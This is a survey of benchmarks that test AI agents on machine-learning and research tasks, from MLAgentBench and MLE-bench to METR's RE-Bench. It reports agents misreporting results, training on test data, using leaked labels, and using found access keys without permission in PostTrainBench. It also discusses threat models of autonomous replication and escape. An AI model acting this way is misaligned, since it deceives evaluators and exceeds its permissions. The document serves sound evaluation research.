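The agent receives the data, a description of the goal and usually a program called `train.py` that trains a simple model. It reads the files, edits the program, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to try next. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, which was 30 actions for GPT-4 and 50 for Anthropic's Claude 1. The scoring script is in a folder that the agent can't see, according to the *MLAgentBench* code repository.

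In one run, Claude 1 worked on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The starting program classified 52.5% of the test images correctly after five passes through the training data. The agent first raised the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, and accuracy fell sharply. It then tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, and got 49.3%. Finally, it gave the model more filters for detecting visual patterns, got 64.3%, and submitted that version.

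A run succeeds if its final result beats the starting program's average result by more than 10%. For CIFAR-10, the threshold is 57.8% accuracy if the 10% is relative to the starting score, or 62.5% if it means percentage points. The run described above exceeded both thresholds.

Any method that works can satisfy this rule, but how hard it is to satisfy depends on the starting program. If a program already has 95% accuracy, a relative improvement of 10% is impossible. Four tasks in the first version had no working starting program, so Huang and colleagues compared the agents with trivial guessing. On IMDb, guessing whether a film review is positive is right half the time, so a model with 61% accuracy would count as a success, although that is a poor result for this dataset.

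### Old datasets and new ones

In the first tests, GPT-4 did best on almost every task. It succeeded in almost 90% of runs on ogbn-arxiv, which probably means seven out of eight. On the recent Kaggle competitions and BabyLM, its success rate was between 0% and 30%, and it never succeeded on BabyLM. The final paper, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), added newer models. Claude 3 Opus did best, with an average success rate of 37.5%, but results still ranged from 100% on older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions.

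Familiarity probably explains part of the difference. Programmers have published many solutions for CIFAR-10, while the recent Kaggle competitions had opened only two to ten months before the first tests. But the newer tasks were also harder. Huang and colleagues had no old and new tasks of equal difficulty to compare, so their results can't separate the two causes.

Claude 1 got stuck fixing its own errors in 40% of the CIFAR-10 runs, often after attempting too complicated a change. In another 20% it claimed results it did not have, so an evaluator who relied on its reports would have overstated its success. One agent reported an accuracy of 26.35% as an improvement, although the starting accuracy, listed just above, was 51.80%. GPT-4 mostly avoided these mistakes, and when it failed, the cause was more often a bad plan.

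### ML-Bench, DSBench and ScienceAgentBench

Three other benchmarks from this period tested different parts of the same work.

| Benchmark | Task | Grader | Early best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Bench (November 2023) | Run existing machine learning projects with the settings a user requests | Runs the code and checks the settings | 50.1% within five attempts, 76.5% for an agent |
| DSBench (September 2024) | 466 questions about financial data and 74 Kaggle modelling tasks | A model checks the answers, and a formula scores the predictions | 34.1% on questions, 34.7% on modelling |
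| ScienceAgentBench (October 2024) | 102 data analyses from 44 published papers | Scoring scripts and rubrics | 33.3% in a 2025 rerun |

*ML-Bench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a routine part of research, getting someone else's code to run. A typical task is to use a particular saved model to generate an image of a girl riding a horse. Computer science graduate students succeeded on 59 of 68 tasks (86.8%). GPT-4o scored 50.1% within five attempts, even with the relevant part of the project's documentation in its prompt. It scored 76.5% as an agent, although it then also had to install the software and download the data. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the agent's ability to run commands, see the errors and try again.

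*DSBench* (2024) improved on MLAgentBench's fixed 10% threshold. For each modelling task, the agent scores (p − b)/(g − b), where p is its result, b is a baseline result and g is the best known result, or zero if it does worse than the baseline. If the baseline has 60% accuracy, the best known result is 90% and the agent reaches 70%, it has closed a third of the gap and scores 33%. The formula also works for measures of error, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. The best agent, GPT-4o in a harness called AutoGen, averaged 34.7% on the modelling tasks. It also answered 34.1% of the financial questions correctly, while people correctly answered 64.1% of a sample.

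Kaggle keeps the answers to its real test sets private, so DSBench held back a fifth of each competition's public training data and tested agents on that. This is a weakness because those answers were already online, and a model could have seen them in training.

For *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues had scientists from several fields check the tasks. Scores stayed low as models improved. In tests for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 33.3% and the newer GPT-5 scored 30.4%, a difference of three tasks. Faulty tasks could easily account for that difference. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects that ScienceAgentBench's creators have confirmed.

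### What replaced them, and what remains in use

By 2024 researchers had shown that agents could carry out a whole experiment and that a hidden script could grade it without a reference answer. But MLAgentBench's experiments were small. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that ran quickly, and each run cost a few dollars. Agents were limited to 50 actions, too few to test whether they could sustain days of research, and some of the datasets were among the most familiar in the field. The success rate also didn't show how well a skilled person would have done. MLE-bench and RE-Bench added comparisons with people in late 2024.

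*MLRC-Bench* (2025) also objected that MLAgentBench and MLE-bench mainly test whether agents can implement known methods, not whether they can invent new ones. It tested MLAgentBench's agent on seven research competitions. The best model, an experimental version of Gemini, closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entrant.

DS-1000 has stayed in use the longest. *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 562 of the 1,000 problems, about as many as Codex-002 had. *DSCodeBench* (2025), which introduced a rival benchmark, criticizes DS-1000 for vague wording, very short solutions and too little variety in its test inputs. Lai and colleagues had considered the informal wording a strength because real users write that way.

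The research institute Ai2 includes DS-1000 in AstaBench, its collection of tests for AI agents, and ranks entries by cost as well as score. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that asks three models for a solution, runs all three programs and accepts the output most of them produce. The agent also rewrites loops as operations on whole arrays, because DS-1000's hidden rules sometimes require this. Part of its score may therefore come from knowledge of how DS-1000 is graded.

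Newer data-science benchmarks cover more of the job. *DSAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on work that starts with finding data, in the notebooks, spreadsheets and terminals that data scientists use. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) provides detailed labels that show which skills an agent lacks.

Researchers still grade agents by how much they improve a starting program, but they now use real research code. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 beat the published baseline in 33.9% of six-hour runs and 49.0% of longer ones. The benchmark separately records how often reward hacking occurs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a GPT-5 agent beat the baseline in only one of 15 runs. The two benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses, so the gap may be due more to the tests than to GPT-5.

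## Competition leaderboards and published papers as yardsticks

Researchers can use Kaggle rankings and published papers to compare agents with skilled people at machine learning work. On Kaggle, thousands of people have competed to build the best model for the same data, and the final rankings are public. Published papers report results that other researchers can try to reproduce. METR hired experts for every task in RE-Bench, which benchmark builders can avoid by using either of these standards.

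### How MLE-bench adapts a Kaggle competition

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents. The OpenAI team began with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped a large group that Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept those that resembled current machine learning work, had clear instructions and could be graded offline. Subjects include the decay of mRNA vaccines and the ink on ancient scrolls. The team estimated that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the tasks in under two hours but would need more than ten hours for 15 others.

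An agent gets the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It must train a model and submit a file of the model's predictions for the test examples. It may not fill in predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. The agent can use a checker to confirm that its file is valid, but the checker doesn't score the predictions. Human competitors often had more feedback, since many competitions let them submit up to five times a day and see a score each time.

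Where Kaggle had kept the test answers private, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually 10% of it, an approach similar to DSBench's. They checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the original and new test sets. Even so, the agents' scores and the human scores they are compared with come from different examples.

### Working out a medal

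Kaggle awards medals by final rank, and the cut-offs depend on the number of teams. MLE-bench applies the same rules to the rank an agent's score would have earned.

| Teams in the competition | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 40% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 10 | Top 20% | Top 40% |
| 250 to 999 | Top 10, plus one for every 500 teams | Top 50 | Top 100 |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10, plus one for every 500 teams | Top 5% | Top 10% |

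*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which a model must predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The competition had 1,688 teams, so gold went to the top 13, silver to teams down to about 84th place and bronze to teams down to about 168th. The competition uses log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. A do-nothing submission scores 1.096, and the gold cut-off is 0.98392.

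An agent whose predictions for the 5,748 test examples have a log loss of 0.980 beats the cut-off and wins gold. An agent with 0.990 misses gold, and any lesser medal depends on how many teams scored better than 0.990. The human scores come from Kaggle's test set of about 25,000 examples, so a small difference between the two test sets could change the agent's medal.

Some medals are much easier to win than others. A competition on detecting insults in online comments had only 50 teams, so fifth place earns gold and twentieth earns bronze.

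MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score across its 75 Kaggle competitions would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won more than 75 Kaggle medals by October 2024.

### AIDE and the first results

Chan and colleagues got their best results with AIDE, a harness that the company Weco AI built for Kaggle-style problems. AIDE has the model write several complete programs and runs them. It then repeatedly picks a program to debug or improve, saving each new version as a branch of the old one. This builds a tree of programs, and AIDE submits the one it rates highest.

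GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose harness OpenHands, and 0.8% with MLAgentBench's harness. Agents in the latter two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements.

OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE did best, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts. It beat the median human entry in 29.4% and failed to produce a valid submission in about 17%. It averaged seven gold medals across the 75 competitions, while a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally, partly because agents could use methods that did not exist when some of the competitions took place.

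Results also depend heavily on which competitions are chosen. Weco AI had reported that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on competitions the company had selected itself, but Chan and colleagues found that models available at the time would have beaten the median competitor in only about 10% of MLE-bench attempts.

With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions, double its single-attempt rate. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's single-attempt score. As with pass@k on HumanEval, these scores count the best attempt, and picking it requires knowing the results. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its score only from 8.7% to 11.8%. Better hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% without a GPU and 10.2% with two, and it never tried to use the second GPU in the logs that the researchers read.

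### Memorized solutions and leaked answers

Winners of Kaggle competitions often explain their methods online, so models' training data may include these explanations. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by the probability it assigned to the text of the competition page and five popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise where the problems came from, and GPT-4o's score went from 8.5% to 8.4%. A plagiarism detector compared medal-winning code with leading public solutions and found no copying.

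These checks make large-scale copying by GPT-4o unlikely. They are weaker evidence about newer models, and they could miss an agent that remembered only a winner's general strategy, such as which kind of model to train. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In early experiments, they found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce rows of another Kaggle competition's data from memory.

Harness builders have since added another route for leaks by giving agents lessons drawn from past competitions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that excluding a competition's own solutions isn't enough, because the winners of a later contest in the same series may have reused the earlier winner's code. The MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of concern about the fairness of such methods.

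OpenAI's *mle bench*, the benchmark's code repository, lists problems with 11 of the 75 competitions, including four that leak test answers. In one of those four, the task is to predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, but the data includes a field naming the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI put off fixing the problems until a planned second version to avoid invalidating existing scores.

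The highest score on that leaderboard is 77.8%, from a system called Disarray in February 2026. OpenAI marks the entry because its builders said it used leaked test labels. The best entries without this mark scored 61.3%. The four known leaks could have added at most 5.3 percentage points, so they can't explain the whole 16.5-point lead. Disarray also combined four models.

### Scores in 2026

Later papers report higher scores without known leaks. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 70.2%, averaged over three runs. In *Pro² Agent* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues describe a system that lists what might be limiting its results and tests one possible fix at a time. It matched the best earlier 24-hour result they knew of, 70.7%, and reached 76.0% with 48 hours. They ran it only once at each time limit, and their comparison excluded systems that used test-set feedback.

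| System and main model | Date | Hours per competition | Attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 16.9% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 | 35.1% |
| ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | 24 | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3% |
| ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | August 2026 | 24 | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | November 2026 | 24 | 70.7% |
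| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | November 2026 | 48 | 76.0% |

Both models and harnesses contributed to the rise. Replacing AIDE with R&D-Agent raised o1-preview's leaderboard score from 17.1% to 22.4%. *Pro² Agent* lists scores from 50.7% to 64.4% for systems built on Gemini 3 Pro. Many later systems also used more powerful GPUs than OpenAI had used.

Extra attempts now help much less than they did for o1-preview, whose medals depended much more on luck. ScienceFlow won a medal in at least one of its three runs in 72.0% of competitions, barely above its average of 70.2% per run, so it tends to fail the same competitions every time.

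Counting medals also hides differences between systems. Pro² Agent had a higher medal rate in 48 hours than the earlier system MARS+ (76.0% to 62.7%), but a lower gold rate (25.3% to 33.8%). *MLE-World* (2026) found that 12 of its 17 competitions never produced a gold, while one with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all golds. In one of its comparisons, the method with more golds beat a smaller share of human entries on average. The paper treats the average share of human entries beaten as the better measure because it gives credit for improvement in every competition.

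*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* makes a similar case with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests. The benchmark's full scores separate the top ten agents into three groups, but all ten fall into one group if each contest counts only as a pass or a fail against the median human.

The original competitions are also becoming harder to use. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that two of them, including the one on insults, have closed permanently and their official data is no longer available.

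Success on Kaggle problems does not carry over to every specialist field. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia and colleagues, 2026) tested AIDE and two other systems on medical imaging challenges, using models including GPT-5. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts because the agents lacked medical knowledge and engineering skill.

MLE-bench also leaves out much of a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues note that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success, while real researchers often have to produce these themselves. A medal shows that an agent can build and tune a strong model for a problem someone else has defined.

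### Rerunning a paper's code: CORE-Bench

Reproducing published research takes less invention but a lot of practical work. *CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and basic documentation, and has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. Easier levels give more instructions. The benchmark's own agent, CORE-Agent, scored 60% on the easiest level.

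In 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested models with CORE-Agent on the hardest level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6%, and the newer GPT-5 scored 26.7%. Faulty grading and a restrictive harness may have lowered these scores, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then checked the tasks by reading records of agents' work. They found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts, some of which let an agent copy the answer from a results file without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose such problems.

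The corrected version has 39 tasks, and agents soon saturated it too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex but 51.3% with CORE-Agent, so the benchmark can still show large differences between harnesses. Top agents did about as well on 19 new tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized experiment with 20 papers. People working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone. The true benefit may be larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished. But agents gave their users little help in deciding which answers to trust. In repeated tests of five models, 93% of answers were right, but the models' average stated confidence was 32% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

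*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a site where researchers share code that already runs. In some fields, though, more than half of computational results can't be reproduced even with the original code and data. A near-perfect score on CORE-Bench therefore doesn't show how well an agent would handle a paper whose code is broken or whose results are wrong.

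### Rebuilding a paper from scratch: PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) gives the agent one of 20 machine learning papers and no code. The agent has to write the code, run the experiments and try to obtain the same results. There is rarely a single right program, so PaperBench grades each attempt with a detailed rubric for that paper. The papers' own authors helped develop these rubrics, according to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025).

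A rubric is a tree. The whole replication is at the top and divides into smaller and smaller parts, down to the leaves, which are criteria that the grader can mark as met or not met. Every part has a weight, and the score for each part is the weighted average of the scores below it.

Here is an invented rubric with three leaves, for a paper that proposes a new way to train an image classifier:

| Branch and its weight | Leaf and its weight within the branch | Result |
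|---|---|---|
| Method (3) | The code correctly implements the new training method (2) | Met |
| Method (3) | The training ran with the paper's settings (1) | Not met |
| Main finding (1) | The new method beats the old one by about the reported margin (1) | Not met |

The method branch scores 2/3 because the agent met criteria worth 2 out of 3, and the finding branch scores zero. The overall score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0)/4, or 50%. If the training had also run but the finding had still not appeared, the score would have been 75%. An agent can therefore earn a good score without reproducing the paper's main result.

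A language model grades the work because experts would take far too long to check every leaf. OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of human graders. The best model grader, based on o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's "met" verdicts that were correct with the share of truly met criteria that it identified, so individual verdicts are often wrong at this score. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over a long rubric, but a grader that is consistently too generous would still inflate the total. *NL2Repo-Bench* avoids model graders for this reason and uses the original projects' tests, but most papers have no such tests.

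Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score in the first tests, at 21.0%. OpenAI also recruited people with advanced training in machine learning to try some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Even the human attempts met less than half of the weighted criteria, so 100% is not a realistic standard for two days' work.

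Full runs are slow and expensive, so OpenAI made a lighter version called PaperBench Code-Dev, which checks only the code, without running it. In the invented example, only the first leaf would count, so the same submission would score 100% instead of 50%. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Both replication benchmarks test whether an agent can carry out someone else's idea. The agent learns from the paper which question to ask and which method worked, so it avoids the failed experiments the original researchers probably ran.

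### Improvements with no known best answer

In other benchmarks, agents try to get the best result they can, with no human solution to copy. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes the 13 tasks in MLGym, a benchmark from 2025. They range from classifying photographs to finding good strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The main measure is whether an agent beats a supplied baseline. A second measure also takes into account the quality of its earlier submissions.

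*PostTrainBench* (2026) is closer to the work of an AI company. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one powerful GPU. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. The full test pairs four base models with seven target benchmarks.

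The best agent in the original paper scored 23.2%, while the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. By November 2026 the gap was much smaller. Chen, Peng and colleagues include these official results in their paper:

| System | Overall score | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Calling software functions (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own versions | 51.1% | 29.2% | 85.0% |
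| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% | 8.3% | 1.5% |

The results vary widely by subject. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developers' versions at calling software functions, a narrow skill, but scored only about a quarter as high in mathematics. Opus 5 failed almost completely at function calling.

For one base model, Qwen3-4B, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores of 4.5% for the untrained version and 44.8% for the developer's version. The version that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap. The comparison is uneven in both directions. Developers can use far more than the agent's ten hours on one GPU, but they have to make one assistant that handles many kinds of request. The agent trains a separate model for each benchmark and can ignore everything else.

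Agents also cheated. *PostTrainBench* reports that some trained their models on the test questions, and some downloaded an already trained assistant instead of training their own. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data.

Researchers are now designing systems specifically for PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that structure the agent's work, for instance by recording different attempts to prepare data. Some future gains may therefore come from fitting agents to the benchmark, as happened with the specialized harnesses for MLE-bench.

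PostTrainBench gives agents more freedom than MLE-bench because they have to find their own data, but its builders still choose the base model, the target and the time limit. Agents never have to decide whether a skill is worth improving or whether the benchmark measures it well.

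## METR's autonomy tasks and research engineering environments, 2023 to 2024

METR's first evaluations tested whether an AI system could act, gain resources and keep itself running without people, which would require it to code. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group run by Paul Christiano that worked on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. According to *ARC Evals is now METR*, PulseAugur's collection of the organization's announcements, ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and started a team called ARC Evals to explore independent tests of the newest models. METR says the team became a separate non-profit in December 2023 and took the name Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

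Barnes described the approach to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). METR starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what a model would have to do, and turns those activities into repeatable tasks. Barnes argued that builders of ordinary benchmarks tend to choose questions that are quick to write and mark, and that models often master these before they can do the real work. A medical exam, for instance, is a fairly good guide to how well a person will do as a doctor but a much worse guide for a model.

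### Twelve tasks for early agents

The team's first report on this question, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its strategy when something fails. The definition doesn't require the system to escape from its developer, because a thief could also copy the model and run it. Kinniment and colleagues worried that nobody could put a limit on what such a system might do, since thousands of copies could spend years earning money and improving themselves.

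METR built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. One of the hardest was to retrain a language model to handle longer texts. All 12 were meant to be easier than surviving unaided in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from able to survive that way.

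The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up a number on Wikipedia. On harder tasks, the agents often made sensible plans but got stuck repeating a failed step or invented a result. In one task, an agent had to make sure its own harness would restart after a crash. It guessed wrongly where the harness was and tried to stop any program with a similar name. If the real harness had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down.

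The four agents tested were simple, so these results don't show the most that the models could do. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version with nearly the same harness, although OpenAI had not trained it for these tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out much more capable agents in the next generation of models. They also replaced the models' refusals with phrases like "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", to measure ability rather than willingness.

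### Grading tasks by human time

Twelve tasks that a person marks as complete, partly complete or failed can't show much about the rate of progress. In March, METR (2024) published an example protocol that used a larger set of tasks and sorted them into levels by how long they take a person. Each level covers tasks up to four times as long as those in the level below. The last column shows an invented agent from the protocol.

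| Level | Time for a person | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | Answer a very quick coding question | 100% |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 94% |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | Repair a problem on a Linux server | 80% |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | Work out what a hidden function computes | 50% |
| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | Replicate a machine learning paper | 10% |
| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% |
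| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | Break into a computer network and take it over | 0% |

An evaluator adds the success rates to get a single score, here L = 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. The score in minutes is 4^L, or about 102 minutes (1.7 hours). Adding tasks to a level doesn't change a model's expected score, because every level keeps the same weight.

Agents with very different abilities can get the same score. Another of METR's invented agents fails 30% of the tasks in level 1 but completes 20% of those in level 6. Its score is 2.8 hours, higher than the first agent's, even though it is much less reliable at short tasks. METR acknowledged that human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model, and that it had not yet checked whether the score rose smoothly as models improved.

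The suite METR used that year had 77 tasks in 30 families, or groups of similar tasks. The tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, and general research and computer use, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-4o System Card*. METR compared GPT-4o's performance with that of people under different time limits. It later tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview and found that neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently say how much more they might be capable of.

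METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains where the human times came from. METR hired experts to do the tasks on the same machines as the agents. The experts could use a web browser but not a language model. By then the suite had 83 tasks. METR's experts lacked the specialist knowledge for 12 of them, so METR relied on less rigorous trials or its own estimates for those. The other times were rough too, because few people attempted each task and their speeds varied a lot. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took experts about 30 minutes.

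METR designed all these tasks to be easier than real cybercrime, self-replication or AI research. An agent that failed them was therefore unlikely to be dangerous in these ways, but one that matched people on them was not necessarily dangerous. As models improved, METR needed harder tasks to get useful evidence.

### Why AI research became the target

According to a copy of a METR post kept by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then included tests for self-replication in their safety policies, and 27 countries had named it as a possible severe risk. But it is hard to say exactly which abilities a system would need to self-replicate, because that depends on how it earns money, who tries to stop it, and how well they do so. The law also limits realistic tests, since an evaluator can't let an agent commit fraud to see whether it would succeed.

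Some people doubted that autonomous replication deserved so much attention. One commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a LessWrong post calling for more concern about the risk, pointed out that a rogue system would have to hide from the authorities while keeping up with AI laboratories that had far more computing power. The commenter said that researchers had introduced self-replication mainly as an easily measured benchmark that would rise along with other dangers, and that people had since mistaken it for the danger itself. In a November 2024 post, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, though its researchers disagreed about how likely that was.

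The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later tested replication directly with RepliBench, which divides the problem into 20 families of tasks. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the families. It could rent suitable computers and handle cryptocurrency, but no model passed the identity check a bank would require.

METR put more of its effort into testing whether models could do AI research. A 2024 job advertisement, *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, gives the main reason: a system with this ability might help create much stronger systems, and new dangerous abilities could then appear faster than people could prepare for them. The advertisement calls this a "capabilities explosion". Barnes told Filan that any other risk might then arrive very quickly, and that someone who stole the model could use it to catch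 up. Such a model would also undermine the tests, because evaluators can only try a limited number of ways to bring out a model's abilities, and a model that could do that work for itself might find abilities they had missed.

Barnes saw AI research as a sign of how much time is left before other threats arrive, and so of how early developers need to take precautions, rather than as a threat in its own right. Colleagues at METR saw it somewhat differently, and Barnes conceded that it might be more natural to say simply that a large acceleration of AI research would be frightening.

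AI research also has a practical advantage as a subject for tests. Filan suggested that testing for some other dangerous skill requires experts in that field as well as in machine learning, while for AI research they are the same people. Barnes agreed, but these experts are scarce and expensive. Their results can also be misleading. In an early trial, an engineer from Anthropic spent the whole session on an ambitious idea that did not work and scored zero. A simpler first attempt would have earned something, so the zero was a poor measure of the engineer's ability.

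### The design of RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven environments, each with an open-ended machine learning problem, a working but mediocre starting solution, and limited hardware. An AI agent or a person tries to improve on the starting solution as much as possible in the time allowed. Doing well takes experiments, programming skill and careful use of the available computing power.

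In one environment, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent starts with a program that fine-tunes a language model and must make the program run faster without changing what it produces. There are many possible ways to save time, and the agent can run the program after each change to see whether it helped. In another environment, the agent must predict the best settings for a large training run that it isn't allowed to carry out. It can train only much smaller models, so it has to look for a pattern in how their behavior changes with size and extrapolate. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws, and AI companies use them to plan expensive training runs.

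These problems measure success in different units, so METR converts each result to a common scale, using the same kind of formula as DSBench:

score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

The starting result comes from the supplied solution, and the reference result comes from a solution by an expert who had much longer than eight hours. Suppose a starting model answers 40% of questions correctly, the reference model answers 90%, and an agent's model answers 72%. The agent's score is (72 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 32/50 = 0.64. An agent can score above 1 by doing better than the reference.

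For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional experience in machine learning, or about ten attempts per environment. Most tasks in the autonomy suite had received far fewer. METR found these people through its staff's contacts, its own job applicants and graduate programmes, and matched them to problems in their areas. Their average score was 0.64. They could use language models, so RE-Bench compares agents working alone with experts who could get help from AI.

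### Two hours and longer

In the first results, the best agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had longer. An agent can write and run code within minutes, while a person needs time just to understand the problem, but the experts then gained more from extra time.

METR often divided an agent's time into several separate runs and kept the best score, a method it calls best-of-k, so not all of the longer time budgets represent continuous work. The table shows how this worked for DeepSeek-V3, which METR tested after the first results came out.

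| Total time | Human score | DeepSeek-V3's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | One expert's score after two hours | Best of 4 half-hour runs |
| 8 hours | One expert's score after eight hours | Best of 16 half-hour runs |
| 16 hours | Best of two experts' eight-hour attempts | Best of 32 half-hour runs |

DeepSeek-V3 worked on each problem in runs of at most half an hour. Its eight-hour score therefore reflects its best short attempt, not whether it could sustain a day's research. METR chose the half-hour limit after a few trials with different lengths. It set up other models differently, for example giving o1 two-hour runs.

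Taking the best of several runs is fairer on RE-Bench than with pass@k, because RE-Bench agents can usually check their own scores as they work. The scaling-law problem is an exception, because a model can do well by guessing lucky numbers. If one run in five made a lucky guess, a set of 16 runs would include at least one 97% of the time. METR left this environment out when it tested DeepSeek-V3, so those results cover only six of the seven environments.

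The human scores have weaknesses as well. METR asked people to get a good result within two hours and the best possible result within eight. This discouraged the kind of gamble that left Anthropic's engineer with nothing, but aiming for both may have lowered both scores. METR also warns that the best of several eight-hour attempts may not show what people would achieve with more time. One person with 32 hours could build on the first day's work, which four people working separately can't do, so the results may understate the experts' lead at the longest time limits.

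RE-Bench also has only seven environments, so a strong or weak result in one can noticeably move the average. The problems are small and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve waiting days for a training run and working in a large codebase written by other people. Like MLE-bench, RE-Bench gives agents a clear problem and an automatic measure of success. Most of these differences probably favour agents, so a low score is better evidence that a model can't automate research than a high score is that it can.

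### Later scores and false ones

With eight hours per environment, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. It needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one. METR concluded that DeepSeek-V3 probably couldn't do enough AI research by itself to speed up progress significantly.

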